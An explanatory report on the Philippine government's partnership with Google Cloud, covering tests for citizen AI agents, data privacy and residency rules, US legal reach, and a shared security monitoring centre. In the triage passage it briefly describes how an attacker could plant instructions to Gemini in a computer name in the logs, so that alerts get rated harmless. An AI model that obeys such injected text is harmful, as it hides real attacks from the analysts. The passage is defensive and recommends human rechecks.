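Before a launch, DICT could test whether an agent gives the right permit fee in the right city, which even a complete set of language scores would not show. It could collect 200 real questions in each language, ask the responsible offices for the correct answers, and put each question to the agent both in writing and as a recording. If 95% of the answers in a language were right, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. If the agent answered 95% of written Cebuano questions correctly but only 75% of spoken ones, DICT could launch the written version and keep working on speech. The recordings should include older people, regional accents and noisy streets, because clear studio speech would make the agent look better than it is.

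### Government chatbots elsewhere

New York City's MyCity chatbot shows that official documents alone do not make a chatbot reliable. The city launched it in October 2023 to help business owners, and it drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he would shut it down.

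Britain's Government Digital Service was more careful with GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the government's website. In its first trial, nearly 70% of users who responded found the answers useful, but the team concluded that the answers were not accurate enough for a government site. It published that result and limited the next trial, in late 2024, to 15,000 business users, so the chatbot's mistakes reached far fewer people while the team was still correcting them.

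Valenzuela, a city in Metro Manila, limits its chatbot, DotBot, to questions about the city's social assistance, and four social workers manage it after three months of training, according to the Manila Bulletin. There is no published accuracy figure for DotBot either, but four people who know one city's aid rules are more likely to notice a wrong answer than a national team responsible for every permit. DICT could copy both approaches by starting with one service in a few cities and expanding only after publishing the error rate.

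### People the app does not reach

BitPinas reported more than 61 million downloads of the eGovPH app, which DICT equated with about 75% of Filipino adults. That implies about 81 million adults, but DICT also said that 92 million digital IDs cover about 95% of adults, which implies about 97 million. At least one of the percentages must be wrong, perhaps because the IDs include children. One person can also download the app on two phones, or download it and never open it. Lamiel (2026) found in *eGov app* that many Filipinos had never heard of the app or had little interest in it, and that some worried about privacy.

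President Marcos wanted the app to be simple enough for anyone who can use Facebook, which has 89 million Filipino users, according to Reganit (2025). Facebook use is a sensible test of skill but not of access, because Philippine mobile carriers have long sold cheap packages that include Facebook but not the rest of the internet. A regular Facebook user may therefore have no data for a government app, and free public Wi-Fi helps only people who can get to it.

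Many people without data could use an agent that answered ordinary phone calls or SMS. Google Cloud wrote that Filipinos could "speak or text", and "text" often means SMS in the Philippines, but the announcement places the agents inside e-government platforms. Speech recognition would also be harder over phone calls because the sound quality is worse.

Some people will always need help from a person. Uson (2025) reports in *GUIDE* that in July 2025 the government opened a physical service centre in San Juan, Metro Manila, to accompany the app, and planned to open others in the capital region before the rest of the country. A farmer in a remote province, who is more likely to need help in an untested language, is also less likely to live near one of these centres.

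A human fallback needs enough trained staff. If the agents received 20,000 questions a day and passed 5% of them to people, staff would handle 1,000 conversations a day. At ten minutes each, these would take about 167 hours, which would require 28 employees who each spend six hours a day talking to citizens. The employees would need to speak the citizen's language, see what the agent had already said so the citizen wouldn't have to explain everything again, and have the authority to correct the agent's answer instead of only repeating it.

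Demand would be highest after a typhoon, when ten times as many questions would require 280 employees. The app may also fail then. YugaTech reported that technical problems had recently taken the AI service offline, and DICT promised better reliability "during periods of high demand". For disaster relief, local governments should therefore keep radio announcements, staffed phone lines and printed notices in barangay halls, and update them at the same time as the agent's documents.

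## What rules apply, and what protects the data agencies put in?

The Philippines has no general law on AI. The main rules an agency has to follow when it uses Gemini Enterprise are the Data Privacy Act of 2012 and three from 2026: the *Implementing Rules and Regulations of the E-Governance Act*, Joint Memorandum Circular No. 003 on AI in the public sector, and *Executive Order No. 119* on government data.

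| Rules | Whom they cover | What an agency has to do | If it does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Privacy Act | Public and private bodies | Protect personal data, even when a supplier handles it | Damages, fines or prison |
| E-Governance Act rules (March 2026) | All branches and local governments | Connect public services to eGovPH and meet DICT's standards | DICT can certify and publish the failure |
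| Joint Memorandum Circular No. 003 (June 2026) | Government agencies | Govern its use of AI and hold suppliers to the same standards | Probably ordinary civil service discipline |
| Executive Order No. 119 (July 2026) | National agencies, state companies and state universities | Classify its data and store each class in a permitted place | Administrative sanctions |

### The circular on AI

DICT and the Civil Service Commission issued Joint Memorandum Circular No. 003 on 9 June 2026, 13 days before DICT and Google Cloud announced the partnership. The circular is the only one of the four that is mainly about AI. The Manila law firm Quisumbing Torres (2026) describes it as a "principles-based framework" that applies broadly across government agencies and sets requirements on governance, accountability and data protection.

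Principles bind an agency more loosely than detailed rules do. An auditor can check whether an agency followed a rule that an official must approve every message to a permit applicant. But under a principle that people must oversee the software, one city may have an official read every list of permits while another checks ten lists a month, and both can say they comply. Principles are less likely to go out of date, which is useful when Google can introduce a new kind of agent four months after the circular, but they give little help to a small town that needs specific instructions.

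The circular does not bind Google directly. According to Quisumbing Torres, agencies "are expected to ensure" that outside providers meet the same standards, which in practice means putting those standards into a contract. A town that orders 20 licences from the eMarketplace is too small a customer to negotiate terms with Google. PS-DBM could negotiate for every buyer at once, requiring Google to announce changes of model, report data breaches within a fixed time and hand over an agent's records after a serious error.

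Enforcement is also likely to be weaker than under a law. Two agencies can rewrite a circular without Congress, and they cannot use one to create a new crime. An employee who ignored the circular could presumably face a disciplinary case before the Civil Service Commission. That might make staff more careful, but it would not help a citizen who had already received a wrong answer.

Long before the final circular, DICT published a draft in April 2024 that would have covered the executive branch, state companies and local governments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published DICT draft memorandum on the principles and guidelines*. Some departments also have their own rules. The education department sorts AI uses into risk categories with different duties, including human oversight, according to a note on Philippine AI law from PAI Platform. The department is already a Google customer,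 so its staff may have to follow both the department's order and the circular.

### What the E-Governance Act adds

The rules of the E-Governance Act treat AI as an "emerging technology". They require DICT to write a master plan for digital government that holds every programme to the principles of transparency, accountability and robustness. Before publishing the plan, DICT must also assess the privacy risks of every proposed system in it that handles personal data. That would include the citizen agents if they are in the plan and use personal records.

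The rules will also give the eGovPH app access to much more data. Once DICT publishes its technical standards, agencies that already have online services will have 180 days to apply to connect to the app. Local governments that do not build a compliant system of their own must adopt DICT's. Under the "once-only" principle, citizens submit a document once and agencies share it. This would save people from repeatedly copying their birth certificates, but an AI agent with badly set permissions could then expose records from several offices at once.

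DICT is to score agencies on their compliance, but the scorecards are only advisory. It can also issue a certificate of non-compliance after giving the agency at least 15 working days to respond. It may publish the scores and certificates but does not have to. DICT also runs eGovPH and promotes Google's tools, so it would have a conflict of interest if it scored its own agents.

### Who is responsible for personal data?

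The Data Privacy Act distinguishes between a controller, which decides what happens to personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a city connects its permit files to the Gemini Enterprise app, the city is the controller and Google would normally be a processor. The roles are less clear when DICT runs a citizen agent using a city's records, because DICT and the city might both be controllers. They should settle this in writing before launch, since each could otherwise assume the other was answering complaints.

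Under section 21 of the Act, the city, as controller, remains accountable for personal data that it sends to a supplier such as Google, in the Philippines or abroad. The Act does not forbid sending data abroad, but Executive Order No. 119 repeats that the controller must guarantee protection "comparable" to that required in the Philippines.

People also have the right to know when automated processing will be the sole basis for a decision that significantly affects them. The Act's 2016 implementing rules prohibit basing a decision with legal effects solely on automated processing, unless the person consents. The National Privacy Commission, which enforces the Act, issued guidelines on AI in December 2024. They apply the Act to AI systems that process personal data and call for transparency and meaningful human intervention.

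An agency could get around the word "solely" without meaning to. If an agent recommends rejecting 200 relief claims and an official approves all 200 rejections in four minutes, a person has formally made the decisions. But the official spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, too little time to review it. An agency that wants to respect the rule's purpose should therefore record how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the agent. The rule covers only decisions, so it gives no protection when an agent merely explains a requirement.

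### When the agent is wrong

Suppose the stall owner in Cebu City asks a citizen agent which papers she needs, and the agent leaves out a health clearance. She gives up a day's earnings to go to city hall, where an official rejects her application. Who should be held responsible for the mistake?

She can start by checking the Citizen's Charter, the official list of requirements that every government office must publish. Under the Ease of Doing Business Act of 2018, officials may not demand documents that aren't on the list. If the clearance is listed, the agent was wrong and the city was right to reject the application. If it isn't, she can complain about the city to the Anti-Red Tape Authority.

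The agent's mistake would probably not entitle her to a permit. Philippine courts have generally held that the errors of public officials do not bind the state, and they are unlikely to treat software errors differently. Compensation would also be hard to get. PAI Platform notes that the Philippines has no liability rules specific to AI, so responsibility depends on existing principles such as control, negligence and contract.

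Much would therefore depend on how the mistake happened.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The city changed its list and did not tell DICT | The city |
| The agent used Quezon City's guide | DICT, or the developer it hired |
| The agent found the right guide but misstated it | DICT, through testing, and possibly Google |

Even if DICT was at fault, the constitution bars suits against the state without its consent, and few people would pursue a claim over one day's earnings. The Data Privacy Act entitles people to compensation for harm from inaccurate personal data, but a missing health clearance is an error about the city's rules, not about her. She would have a better case if the agent had confused her file with another applicant's. She has no contract with Google, which deals with the government through a reseller.

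A Canadian tribunal was more helpful to a customer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's website chatbot had given a passenger the wrong rule for a discounted fare. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Unlike the stall owner, who only asked her government a question, that passenger had bought a ticket.

DICT could offer a simpler remedy than a lawsuit. Each answer could carry a reference number linked to a record of the question, the answer and the documents behind it. Anyone whose application failed because of the answer could file again without a new fee and receive a small fixed payment. If the agents answered 20,000 questions a day, 1% of the answers were wrong and one wrong answer in ten caused a wasted trip, there would be 20 cases a day. At ₱600 each, the payments would total ₱3 million over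 250 working days, about the price of 139 licences for a year at the ₱1,800 a month assumed earlier. DICT could also use the claims to decide which answers to correct first.

### The courts have stricter rules

The Supreme Court adopted an AI framework for the judiciary on 18 February 2026, almost four months before the circular. A group led by Justice Marvic Leonen developed it, according to Newsbytes.PH's *SC adopts AI governance framework for courts* (2026). Courts may use AI for research, summaries, transcription and translation, but they cannot base a ruling solely on AI output.

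The framework differs from ordinary government purchasing mainly in requiring a court to get the Supreme Court's permission, assess the risks and run a pilot before anyone uses a tool. Staff may not give a tool confidential information without express authority. By contrast, when an agency orders Gemini Enterprise, PS-DBM checks the purchase but not how the agency will use AI.

Users must also disclose which AI tool and version they used, why they used it, how much of the work it did and how closely a person supervised it, according to the Daily Guardian's *PHL Supreme Court adopts AI rules*. The court's framework covers vendors too, according to Olegario's *Supreme Court Sets Governance Framework for Responsible Use of Human-Centered Augmented Intelligence*.

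The whole procedure would be too slow for 200,000 public servants who mostly want help with memos. DICT also lacks the supervisory power over cities that the Supreme Court has over every lower court. But an agency could easily adopt the disclosure rule. A note on the fertiliser brief could give the model's version and the name of the person who checked the prices. It would take a minute to write and would be valuable if Google later found a fault in that version.

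Leonen said in September that government institutions should treat technology as a way to improve public services, not as an end in itself, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Leonen* (2026). The economy secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, gave a similar warning that month, telling a forum on monitoring and evaluation that the task was "not to surrender judgment to automation", Lopez reported. Balisacan was talking about government AI in general, especially its use in monitoring public programmes, not about the partnership with Google.

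He also saw benefits, such as finding problems in a programme sooner and reducing reporting delays. But he wanted staff to understand how the software works, examine the basis of its output and remain responsible for decisions. This would be difficult for staff who have attended only one webinar.

### Congress and the new AI council

Balisacan's views have carried more weight since 12 November 2026, when President Marcos signed Executive Order No. 131. The order adopts a national AI framework and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports to the president, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026). The executive secretary chairs the council, and Balisacan's department provides the vice chair. The framework covers ethics, standards, risk-based policy tools, and the resources agencies need.

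In March, MEXC's *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) listed one Senate bill and five House bills that would create a similar body by law. One of them, House Bill 13, also addresses job losses and had been pending since July 2025, according to Policy Observatory's *HB 00013*. The president's decision to create a council himself suggests that Congress was not close to passing any of the bills.

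A council created by executive order is quicker to set up than one created by law, but the next president could abolish it with a signature in 2028. A law could also give citizens a right to compensation, which an executive order could hardly do. The *Inquirer*'s *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* reports that Vietnam has had a general AI law in force since March 2026, while Singapore relies on a national strategy and model frameworks. The Philippines is closer to Singapore's approach for now, though Singapore has far more officials who can turn a framework into working rules.

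### Which records may go into the cloud?

Executive Order No. 119 affects Gemini Enterprise more immediately because it determines where agencies may keep their data. Marcos signed it on 13 July, three weeks after the June announcement, and it took effect two days later, according to Quisumbing Torres' *Philippines new data classification and residency framework* (2026). The order replaces a 1964 classification system designed for paper.

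| Class | Possible harm from a leak | Where an agency may store it |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage to the nation | Philippine territory, including embassies |
| Secret | A danger to national security | Philippine territory |
| Confidential | Embarrassment to the government or unwarranted injury to a person | Philippine territory, or abroad with prior approval |
| Restricted | Other harm that calls for protection | A secure cloud with encryption |
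| Open access | No harm to national security | A secure cloud in any country |

The row for Secret data comes from a report by the state broadcaster, *PBBM modernizes outdated gov't data classification framework* (Campued, 2026). The storage section in the Lawphil Project's online copy of the order omits that class. Read literally, the section would put Secret data under "all other government data", which an agency may store anywhere in the world. The omission is almost certainly a mistake, but DICT should correct it.

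The Confidential class will probably cause the most trouble for Gemini Enterprise. The order limits all the protected classes to matters of national security, yet it defines Confidential data partly by "unwarranted injury to an individual". A list of families receiving welfare has little to do with national security, but publishing it could injure them. If the welfare department classifies the list as Confidential, it needs approval before storing or processing it abroad, whereas it can put open access data on a foreign cloud, subject to the Data Privacy Act. The order also prohibits overclassification, so the department can't choose the highest class just to be safe.

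Agencies must use the class that matches the highest risk they find. Suppose a department connects a shared drive with 10,000 files to the app, and 12 of them are Confidential. If the connector copies the whole drive into a search index abroad, the department would first have to move those 12 files or ask for approval. A connector that searches the original drive on request avoids the permanent copy, but the model may still process the files abroad, and the order requires approval for that too.

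A committee co-chaired by DICT and the National Security Council decides on these requests. DICT, which promotes Google's tools, therefore also helps decide whether agencies may use them for Confidential data abroad. The National Privacy Commission's seat on the committee may help, but a public count of requests and approvals would be a better check. The committee's detailed guidelines were due by 12 November.

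The order "encourages" local governments to adopt it but doesn't require them to. The city in Google Cloud's permit example could therefore put its files in a foreign cloud without classifying them, although the Data Privacy Act would still apply.

National agencies have three years to comply. They must list their data and make a first classification by July 2027, deal with Top Secret and Secret data by July 2028, and finish the rest by July 2029. DICT's target of 200,000 users falls in December 2027, almost nineteen months before the last deadline, so many employees could be searching records that their agencies haven't finished classifying. Agencies may keep using "existing" services in the meantime if they manage the risks, but it is unclear whether that includes AI licences bought after July 2026. A careful agency would classify each collection before connecting it to Gemini.

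### What Google promises about the data

Google promises in its general cloud terms not to use customer data to train or fine-tune AI models without the customer's permission or instruction. This addresses a common fear that a memo typed into the app in Manila might turn up in an answer to someone in another country. The promise does not cover the free version of Gemini, whose terms allow Google to use conversations to improve its products. An agency that bans AI without offering an approved tool may therefore have less protection, because some employees will paste documents into the free version anyway.

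Where data is stored depends partly on the settings an agency chooses. In 2025, Google let customers keep the app's data in the United States, the European Union or a "global" location. None of these would satisfy the general rule for Confidential data. Agencies should check the current choices before ordering and ask separately where the model processes requests, since a promise about storage does not necessarily cover processing.

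Google also sells a version of its cloud that includes Gemini and runs on servers in the customer's own building, without an internet connection. Such a system could meet the location rule for the most sensitive records. It would cost far more than a licence from the eMarketplace, and it could not produce a fertiliser brief that depends on hundreds of web pages.

### When US law could reach it

American courts can reach data stored in the Philippines if an American company controls it. In the Microsoft Ireland case, US investigators wanted emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. A US appeals court ruled in 2016 that their warrant did not cover those emails. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which made the case moot, as *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* recounts. The Act requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in its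 possession, custody or control, wherever the data is stored.

US investigators would normally need a warrant from a judge, based on evidence of a crime, to obtain the contents of a Philippine agency's account. Google could challenge the demand, and might be able to send the investigators to the agency instead. But a court can forbid a provider from telling its customer about a demand. US intelligence agencies have separate powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

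Executive Order No. 119 says that government data remains subject to Philippine law wherever it is. That helps in a Philippine court but cannot cancel an American court's order. The lawyer Russell Stanley Geronimo pointed this out when the executive order appeared, warning that local storage does not necessarily protect data held by US cloud companies from lawful foreign demands, according to Newsbytes.PH's *New EO sets gov’t data residency rules* (2026). He was commenting on the executive order, not the partnership with Google.

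Encryption helps only if Google does not have the key. If an agency stored old case files in Google's cloud but kept the key in Manila, Google could hand over only unreadable data. But Gemini cannot summarise a document while it is encrypted, so any file the agency wants it to use must be readable, at least briefly, on the computers that run the model. The agency therefore has to choose, for each file, whether to keep it secret from Google or use Gemini on it.

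### The argument over data sovereignty

Some supporters of stricter rules in the Philippines see data sovereignty, a country's control over its own data, as an economic opportunity as well as a security matter. Technology executives interviewed by Philstar Tech (2025) favoured a law that would keep citizens' data in the country, because it would push companies such as Google to build local data centres and create skilled jobs. Herns Hermida of Cisco, which sells networking equipment to data centres, said that even some government data "isn't technically in the country".

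American companies opposed an earlier and apparently much tougher draft of the order. Trade associations complained in CCIA's *Multi Association Letter to Ambassador of the Philippines* (2025) that the government was planning broad localisation rules without the required consultations. CCIA is a technology lobby group whose members include Google. Another business group said the draft would shut US cloud providers out of three of the four classes of public data, according to the Manila Bulletin's *US firms raise alarm over Philippine data localization plan* (2025).

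The final order is much friendlier to foreign cloud providers. It permits foreign clouds for most ordinary data and doesn't ban providers based on nationality. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *The Philippine Government Establishes a New Government Data Classification and Residency Framework* (2026) called it the first government-wide policy to link the sensitivity of data to its location. Henry Aguda, then DICT secretary, said the country should protect critical information and remain open to "cloud technologies, and global digital partnerships". Carl Cruz, head of the telecoms company Globe, also supported the order, according to SunStar's *Telco firm backs EO on government data security*.

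The best argument for a large foreign provider is that Philippine agencies face ordinary hackers far more often than American prosecutors. A town with one IT employee is unlikely to protect a server as well as Google can. The town also gets a strong model at once, without waiting for the government to build or host one. The law firm CMS similarly thinks, in *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, that US-based services can suit some customers in Europe and a national cloud others. *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* (2025), from the Canadian law firm Osler, reported no documented cases of foreign authorities obtaining locally processed data from Canadian enterprises. This is reassuring, but secret demands probably wouldn't leave a public record.

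The argument is weaker for records that a foreign government would especially like to see. A trade negotiator's notes before talks with Washington may be safer from criminals at Google than on an old server in Manila, but Google must obey the laws of the country on the other side of the talks. Foreign control can also cause harm without a leak. If a US sanction or a commercial dispute cut off the service, an agency might recover its files within days and still be unable to run the agents its staff depended on. The benefits of Google's security and models probably outweigh these risks for permit lists and health centre hours, but probably not for diplomatic and defence files. The order's storage rules reflect roughly the same judgment.

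*Philippines digital growth needs trusted cloud* (2026), a commentary Philstar published in May, proposed that for the cases in between, DICT and the Cybersecurity Council compare cloud providers on their security audits, legal predictability and protection against unwarranted government access, as well as on price. This would help a department choose between Google and a rival, but someone other than DICT should do the scoring because DICT is Google's partner.

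## How does the cyber defence alliance work?

DICT's Cybersecurity Bureau set up the alliance and runs the National Security Operations Center (NSOC), where the members share Google Cloud's Cybershield system. Neither DICT nor Google Cloud gave a starting date for the alliance. It had 56 members when they announced the partnership. DICT aimed to reach 90 by the end of June 2026, but no later count appears to be public.

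The alliance would have had to add 34 agencies in eight days. That was possible if joining meant a user account and a training session, but unlikely if it meant connecting all of an agency's servers. Google Cloud wrote that the first 56 teams had been "onboarded and trained", which could describe either.

Even 90 agencies would be a small part of the government. DICT's *National Cybersecurity Plan 2023-2028* counts more than 3,900 national and local agencies and units that a planned government network should connect. The first 56 members would be 1.4% of them, and 90 would be 2.3%. Many of the 3,900 are small offices with few computers, so the alliance could protect far more than 2% of the government's sensitive data if it includes the tax bureau and the health insurer, but outsiders can't check whether it does without a list of members.

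The alliance has a clearer place in government policy than the AI tools do. The cybersecurity plan is part of the Philippine Development Plan and calls for a modernised NSOC that monitors agencies and passes incidents to their security teams. DICT had also tried central monitoring years before the partnership, with a system whose first phase covered ten agencies, including the Office of the President and the finance department, according to PTV News' *DICT unveils national cyber intelligence platform*.

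### From a login to a response

DICT and Google Cloud have only outlined their system, but a monitoring centre of this kind usually works as follows. Suppose a payroll clerk at a government agency goes home at 5 p.m. At 2:10 a.m., someone signs in with her password from a computer new to the agency, through a foreign hosting company.

The agency's login server records the account, the time, the internet address and whether the password was correct. A small program sends this record, called a log, to the NSOC. Software there converts logs from many different products into one format so that analysts can search them together. Collecting and converting logs needs no AI, but the rest of the process depends on it. If the agency never connected its login server, the NSOC will not know that anything happened.

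Next, the software compares the address with threat intelligence, which includes lists of addresses, files and methods that investigators have linked to attackers. This is an ordinary lookup, though AI can help build the lists by extracting details from thousands of reports. The lists will not include an address that an attacker rented that evening. The Philippine government also uses a service unrelated to Google. Hunt's *Welcoming the Philippine Government to Have I Been Pwned* explains that this service notifies national security teams when government accounts turn up in newly leaked data. If the clerk's password came from such a leak, the agency might have been able to change it before anyone used it.

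A login can still trigger an alert without a match. A simple rule might flag any login that combines a new computer, a foreign address and an unusual hour. Machine learning can also compare the login with the clerk's normal behaviour, a technique much older than language models.

An analyst then triages the alert, which means deciding whether it deserves attention. Gemini can collect the clerk's recent logins, explain an obscure command and summarise the case. This could save a lot of time, because most alerts are false alarms. Suppose the alliance has 90 agencies with 1,000 employees each, and everyone signs in twice a day. If the rules wrongly flag one in a thousand of these 180,000 logins, analysts get 180 false alarms a day, along with perhaps two alerts about real attackers. At ten minutes each, the 182 alerts take about 30 hours, which would occupy five analysts for six hours each.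 If Gemini's summaries cut the time to two minutes per alert, one analyst could handle them all in about six hours.

That analyst would see 90 false alarms for every real attack, and would be tempted to close the clerk's case if Gemini rated it harmless. An attacker could encourage this mistake through prompt injection, for example by putting instructions to Gemini in a computer's name, which ends up in the logs. The NSOC should have people recheck a sample of the alerts Gemini rated harmless.

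If the login looks suspicious, the analyst investigates what the account did next. Gemini can turn a question in everyday language, such as which servers the clerk's account accessed after 2 a.m., into a database search. The most worrying answer would be the domain controller, the server that manages accounts and passwords in Active Directory, a widely used Microsoft system. Someone who takes over that server can give themselves access to almost everything in the agency.

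Finally, the agency has to respond. It can block the account, disconnect the computer and ask the clerk whether she was working that night. Software can do some of this automatically, but an agency may not want it to lock out a disaster official during a typhoon. Under the cybersecurity plan, the NSOC sends the agency an incident ticket and tracks its progress in a shared system, but somebody at the agency has to act on it.

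### What Mandiant adds

Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022, investigates serious cyber break-ins. Its staff work on attacks around the world, so they may recognise a group's methods from a case in another country before a Philippine analyst has seen them. They can also find out how attackers got in and whether they still have a hidden way back in, which is harder than blocking one stolen account.

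Mandiant's consultants also help governments set up procedures and train staff, according to Google Cloud's *Help governments defend against threats at national scale*. In June, Google Cloud promised the Philippines "specialized Mandiant expertise" but did not specify how many consultants it would provide or whether agencies could call them during an attack. That description would fit either a week of training or a team on call all night, but the team would be far more useful to an agency whose domain controller had just been compromised.

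### A long run of break-ins

A 2023 attack on the national health insurer, PhilHealth, shows the need for better defence. On 22 September, a criminal group attacked the insurer with Medusa, a type of ransomware, according to the Commission on Human Rights, a state body. Ransomware groups lock or steal files and demand payment. The attackers got names, addresses and social security numbers and demanded $300,000, Chi (2024) reported. PhilHealth refused to pay. It later had to admit that the attackers had some members' data, and they had stolen about 700 gigabytes in total, according to the South China Morning Post's *Philippines’ cybersecurity failures exposed as hackers leak state secrets, people’s data*.

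In July 2024, after an attack on the Department of Migrant Workers, a DICT undersecretary blamed the country's weaknesses partly on the lack of a law requiring organisations to report attacks, according to *Cybersecurity a 'team effort,' DICT says after hack attack on DMW* (2024). In April 2025, the national intelligence agency told senators it had already found 234 data breaches in "high-level" agencies that year, according to BusinessWorld's *Need for cybersecurity experts grows as PH goes more digital, says DICT* (2025). The agency's deputy director, Ashley Acedillo, declined to name the victims, GMA News' *NICA* reported.

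Other attacks, such as website defacements, are more visible but often less harmful, because changing what visitors see does not require access to an agency's records. Hackers defaced 19 government websites during an anti-corruption rally in September 2025, according to IBCTV13's *DICT* (2025). In June 2026, shortly before DICT and Google Cloud announced the partnership, hackers defaced the websites of both houses of Congress. DICT reported no loss of sensitive data in the House or Senate defacements, according to Manila Bulletin's *No sensitive data compromised in reported House website defacement* (2026) and *No sensitive data lost in Senate website defacement*.

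Break-ins continued after the announcement. In September, hackers claimed to have taken millions of company and client records from the environment department's pollution bureau, and DICT investigated (Newsbytes.PH's *Hackers claim millions of records from DENR environment bureau exposed; DICT investigates* (2026)). The same month, an intruder broke into the website of the migrant workers department, which had been the victim of the 2024 attack.

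Attackers elsewhere were using more AI by then. In November, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The agency thought AI had made old methods faster and cheaper, and that good security practice would stop nearly all the attacks. It is unclear whether the Philippine break-ins involved AI. If the British assessment is right, a Philippine agency would gain more from updating its software and requiring a second proof of identity at login than from any special defence against AI.

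### The break-in at the migrant workers department

The September attack on the Department of Migrant Workers is the best public test of the alliance so far. A group called HappyGoLuckyPH claimed it had been inside the department's Active Directory for more than a month before it took over a domain controller, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, CICC order 24-hour cyber checks after attacks on gov’t websites* (2026). The authorities confirmed only unauthorized access to the website. If the group's claim is true, it had access by early August, about five weeks after the deadline for 90 agencies to join the alliance.

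DICT does not appear to have disclosed whether the department was a member. If it was, either the NSOC was not receiving the right logs or nobody acted on them, and the alliance would need better connections and alerts. If it wasn't, DICT had left out an agency that holds overseas workers' personal records and that hackers had attacked two years earlier, and the alliance would need more members.

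Security researchers later found evidence that someone had copied nearly 69 gigabytes of database backups from systems linked to overseas employment, according to Newsbytes.PH's *NPC probes alleged theft of 68GB of DMW-linked database backups* (2026). Copying that much at 100 megabits per second takes about an hour and a half, and an unexpected transfer that large should set off an alarm. Spread over 30 days, it would average only 2.3 gigabytes a day, which is easy to miss on a server that already sends out backups.

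Acedillo, who had reported the 234 breaches, argued that the hackers noticed the weakness before the government did. In *DICT, Hello?*, Acedillo (2026) wrote that agencies' networks had "no central visibility" and that DICT's responders depended on logs that agencies handed over after an attack. That is hard to reconcile with Google Cloud's claim in June that the alliance "enables centralized monitoring". Both could be partly right if the NSOC received logs from some agencies but not from the migrant workers department. Acedillo does not mention the alliance or Cybershield, and he has a reason to describe DICT's work harshly because he wants to take cybersecurity away from it. DICT could easily answer him by publishing how many agencies send it logs in real time.

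### Agencies trained and attacks stopped

Membership is the only measure of the alliance that DICT and Google Cloud have published.

| Measure | Public figure |
|---|---|
| Agencies trained to use Cybershield | 56 in June 2026 |
| Agencies that send logs to the NSOC | None |
| Share of their computers that the logs cover | None |
| Attacks detected | None |
| Time between a break-in and its detection | None |
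| Attacks stopped before they did harm | None |

The lower rows matter more, but they need careful definitions. Automated programs constantly probe every computer on the internet, so a centre that counts every blocked scan as an attack can report millions of successes a month. Detected break-ins may rise in the first year, even if the agencies are getting safer, because the NSOC can see more. Time to detection is harder to misread. If it fell from 30 days to two, attackers would have much less time to find and copy records.

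The government's budget does not require any of these figures. DBM's *General Appropriations Act, FY 2026* gives DICT's head office targets of 22,916 active internet access points and 1,400 connected government offices, but no target for security monitoring. It lists the country's rank in a global cybersecurity index as an indicator, but gives the 2026 target as "N/A".

### Protecting the ASEAN summits

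The Philippines chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2026, and Google Cloud said the alliance's system was helping to secure the summits from April to November. In November 2025, as Manila prepared to host the summits, the intelligence agency reported a coordinated cyberattack on government and defence officials, according to *PHL reports uptick in disinformation ahead of ASEAN chairmanship* (Basilio, 2025).

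Some documents about the preparations leaked. DICT called them administrative and found no sign that anyone had broken into ASEAN's systems, according to GMA News' *DICT aware of reports of leaked ASEAN administrative papers*. Log monitoring might not have prevented the leak. If an employee with permission to read the papers photographed the screen, no login would have looked suspicious.

Esquierda (2026) reported in *ASEAN Summit WiFi Disruption* that extra security against AI-driven threats temporarily disrupted the Wi-Fi at the summit's media centre in Pasay City in November. It is unclear whether Cybershield was involved. The incident shows that defences can interrupt legitimate work, and an agency whose defences block its own staff often enough will come under pressure to switch them off.

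DICT and Google Cloud do not appear to have published how many attacks on the summits the system detected or stopped. The absence of a major break-in at a summit is weak evidence that Cybershield works, because the same could have happened with other tools or if nobody had made a serious attempt.

Evidence from other governments is no stronger. Thailand's National Cyber Security Agency also chose Cybershield to replace separate monitoring systems with a central one, according to Digital Watch's *Thailand strengthens cybersecurity with Google Cloud*. On Google's product page, the head of Kuwait's government IT agency praises the approach but describes what it "will allow" Kuwait to do. The page gives no results from any country.

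### Why share a monitoring centre?

The best argument for the alliance is that most agencies could not do this work alone. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people each working 40 hours, not counting holidays and sick leave. The 90 agencies would need 378 analysts to do this separately, while a shared centre with ten analysts always on duty would need 42.

Even 42 may be a lot for DICT, whose national response team had fewer than 30 people, according to the cybersecurity plan. They investigated incidents, tested agencies' systems, looked for threats, analysed malicious software and trained others. Even if they had given up all their other work, they could have kept no more than seven analysts on duty around the clock. DICT may have hired more people since, and Gemini's summaries could help a small team most.

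Members can also warn each other. If analysts confirm that the 2 a.m. login at the clerk's agency was an attack, they can search the other 89 agencies' logs for the same address within minutes. Without a shared system, each agency would have to find the attacker on its own, or wait for an emailed warning and then search its own logs.

### If the centre fails

Central monitoring also gives attackers a more valuable target. They could learn from the NSOC's logs which agencies use old software, who has administrator accounts and which alerts nobody answered. HappyGoLuckyPH claimed to have reached the migrant workers department's security management consoles, so hackers evidently know how useful such tools are. An attacker who controlled the equivalent tools at the NSOC might be able to hide alerts for every member at once.

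Two security incidents at DICT give reason to take this risk seriously. In September 2026, it investigated the possible exposure of 410 files from 48 companies in its programme for accrediting security testers, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT probes exposure of files tied to cyber accreditation program* (2026). A week later, it confirmed that hackers had defaced a website it was still developing, as Newsbytes.PH's *DICT confirms defacement of test website, reviews security* (2026) reports. Neither incident involved the NSOC's monitoring system, but DICT needs stronger protection than other agencies because it holds information about their weaknesses.

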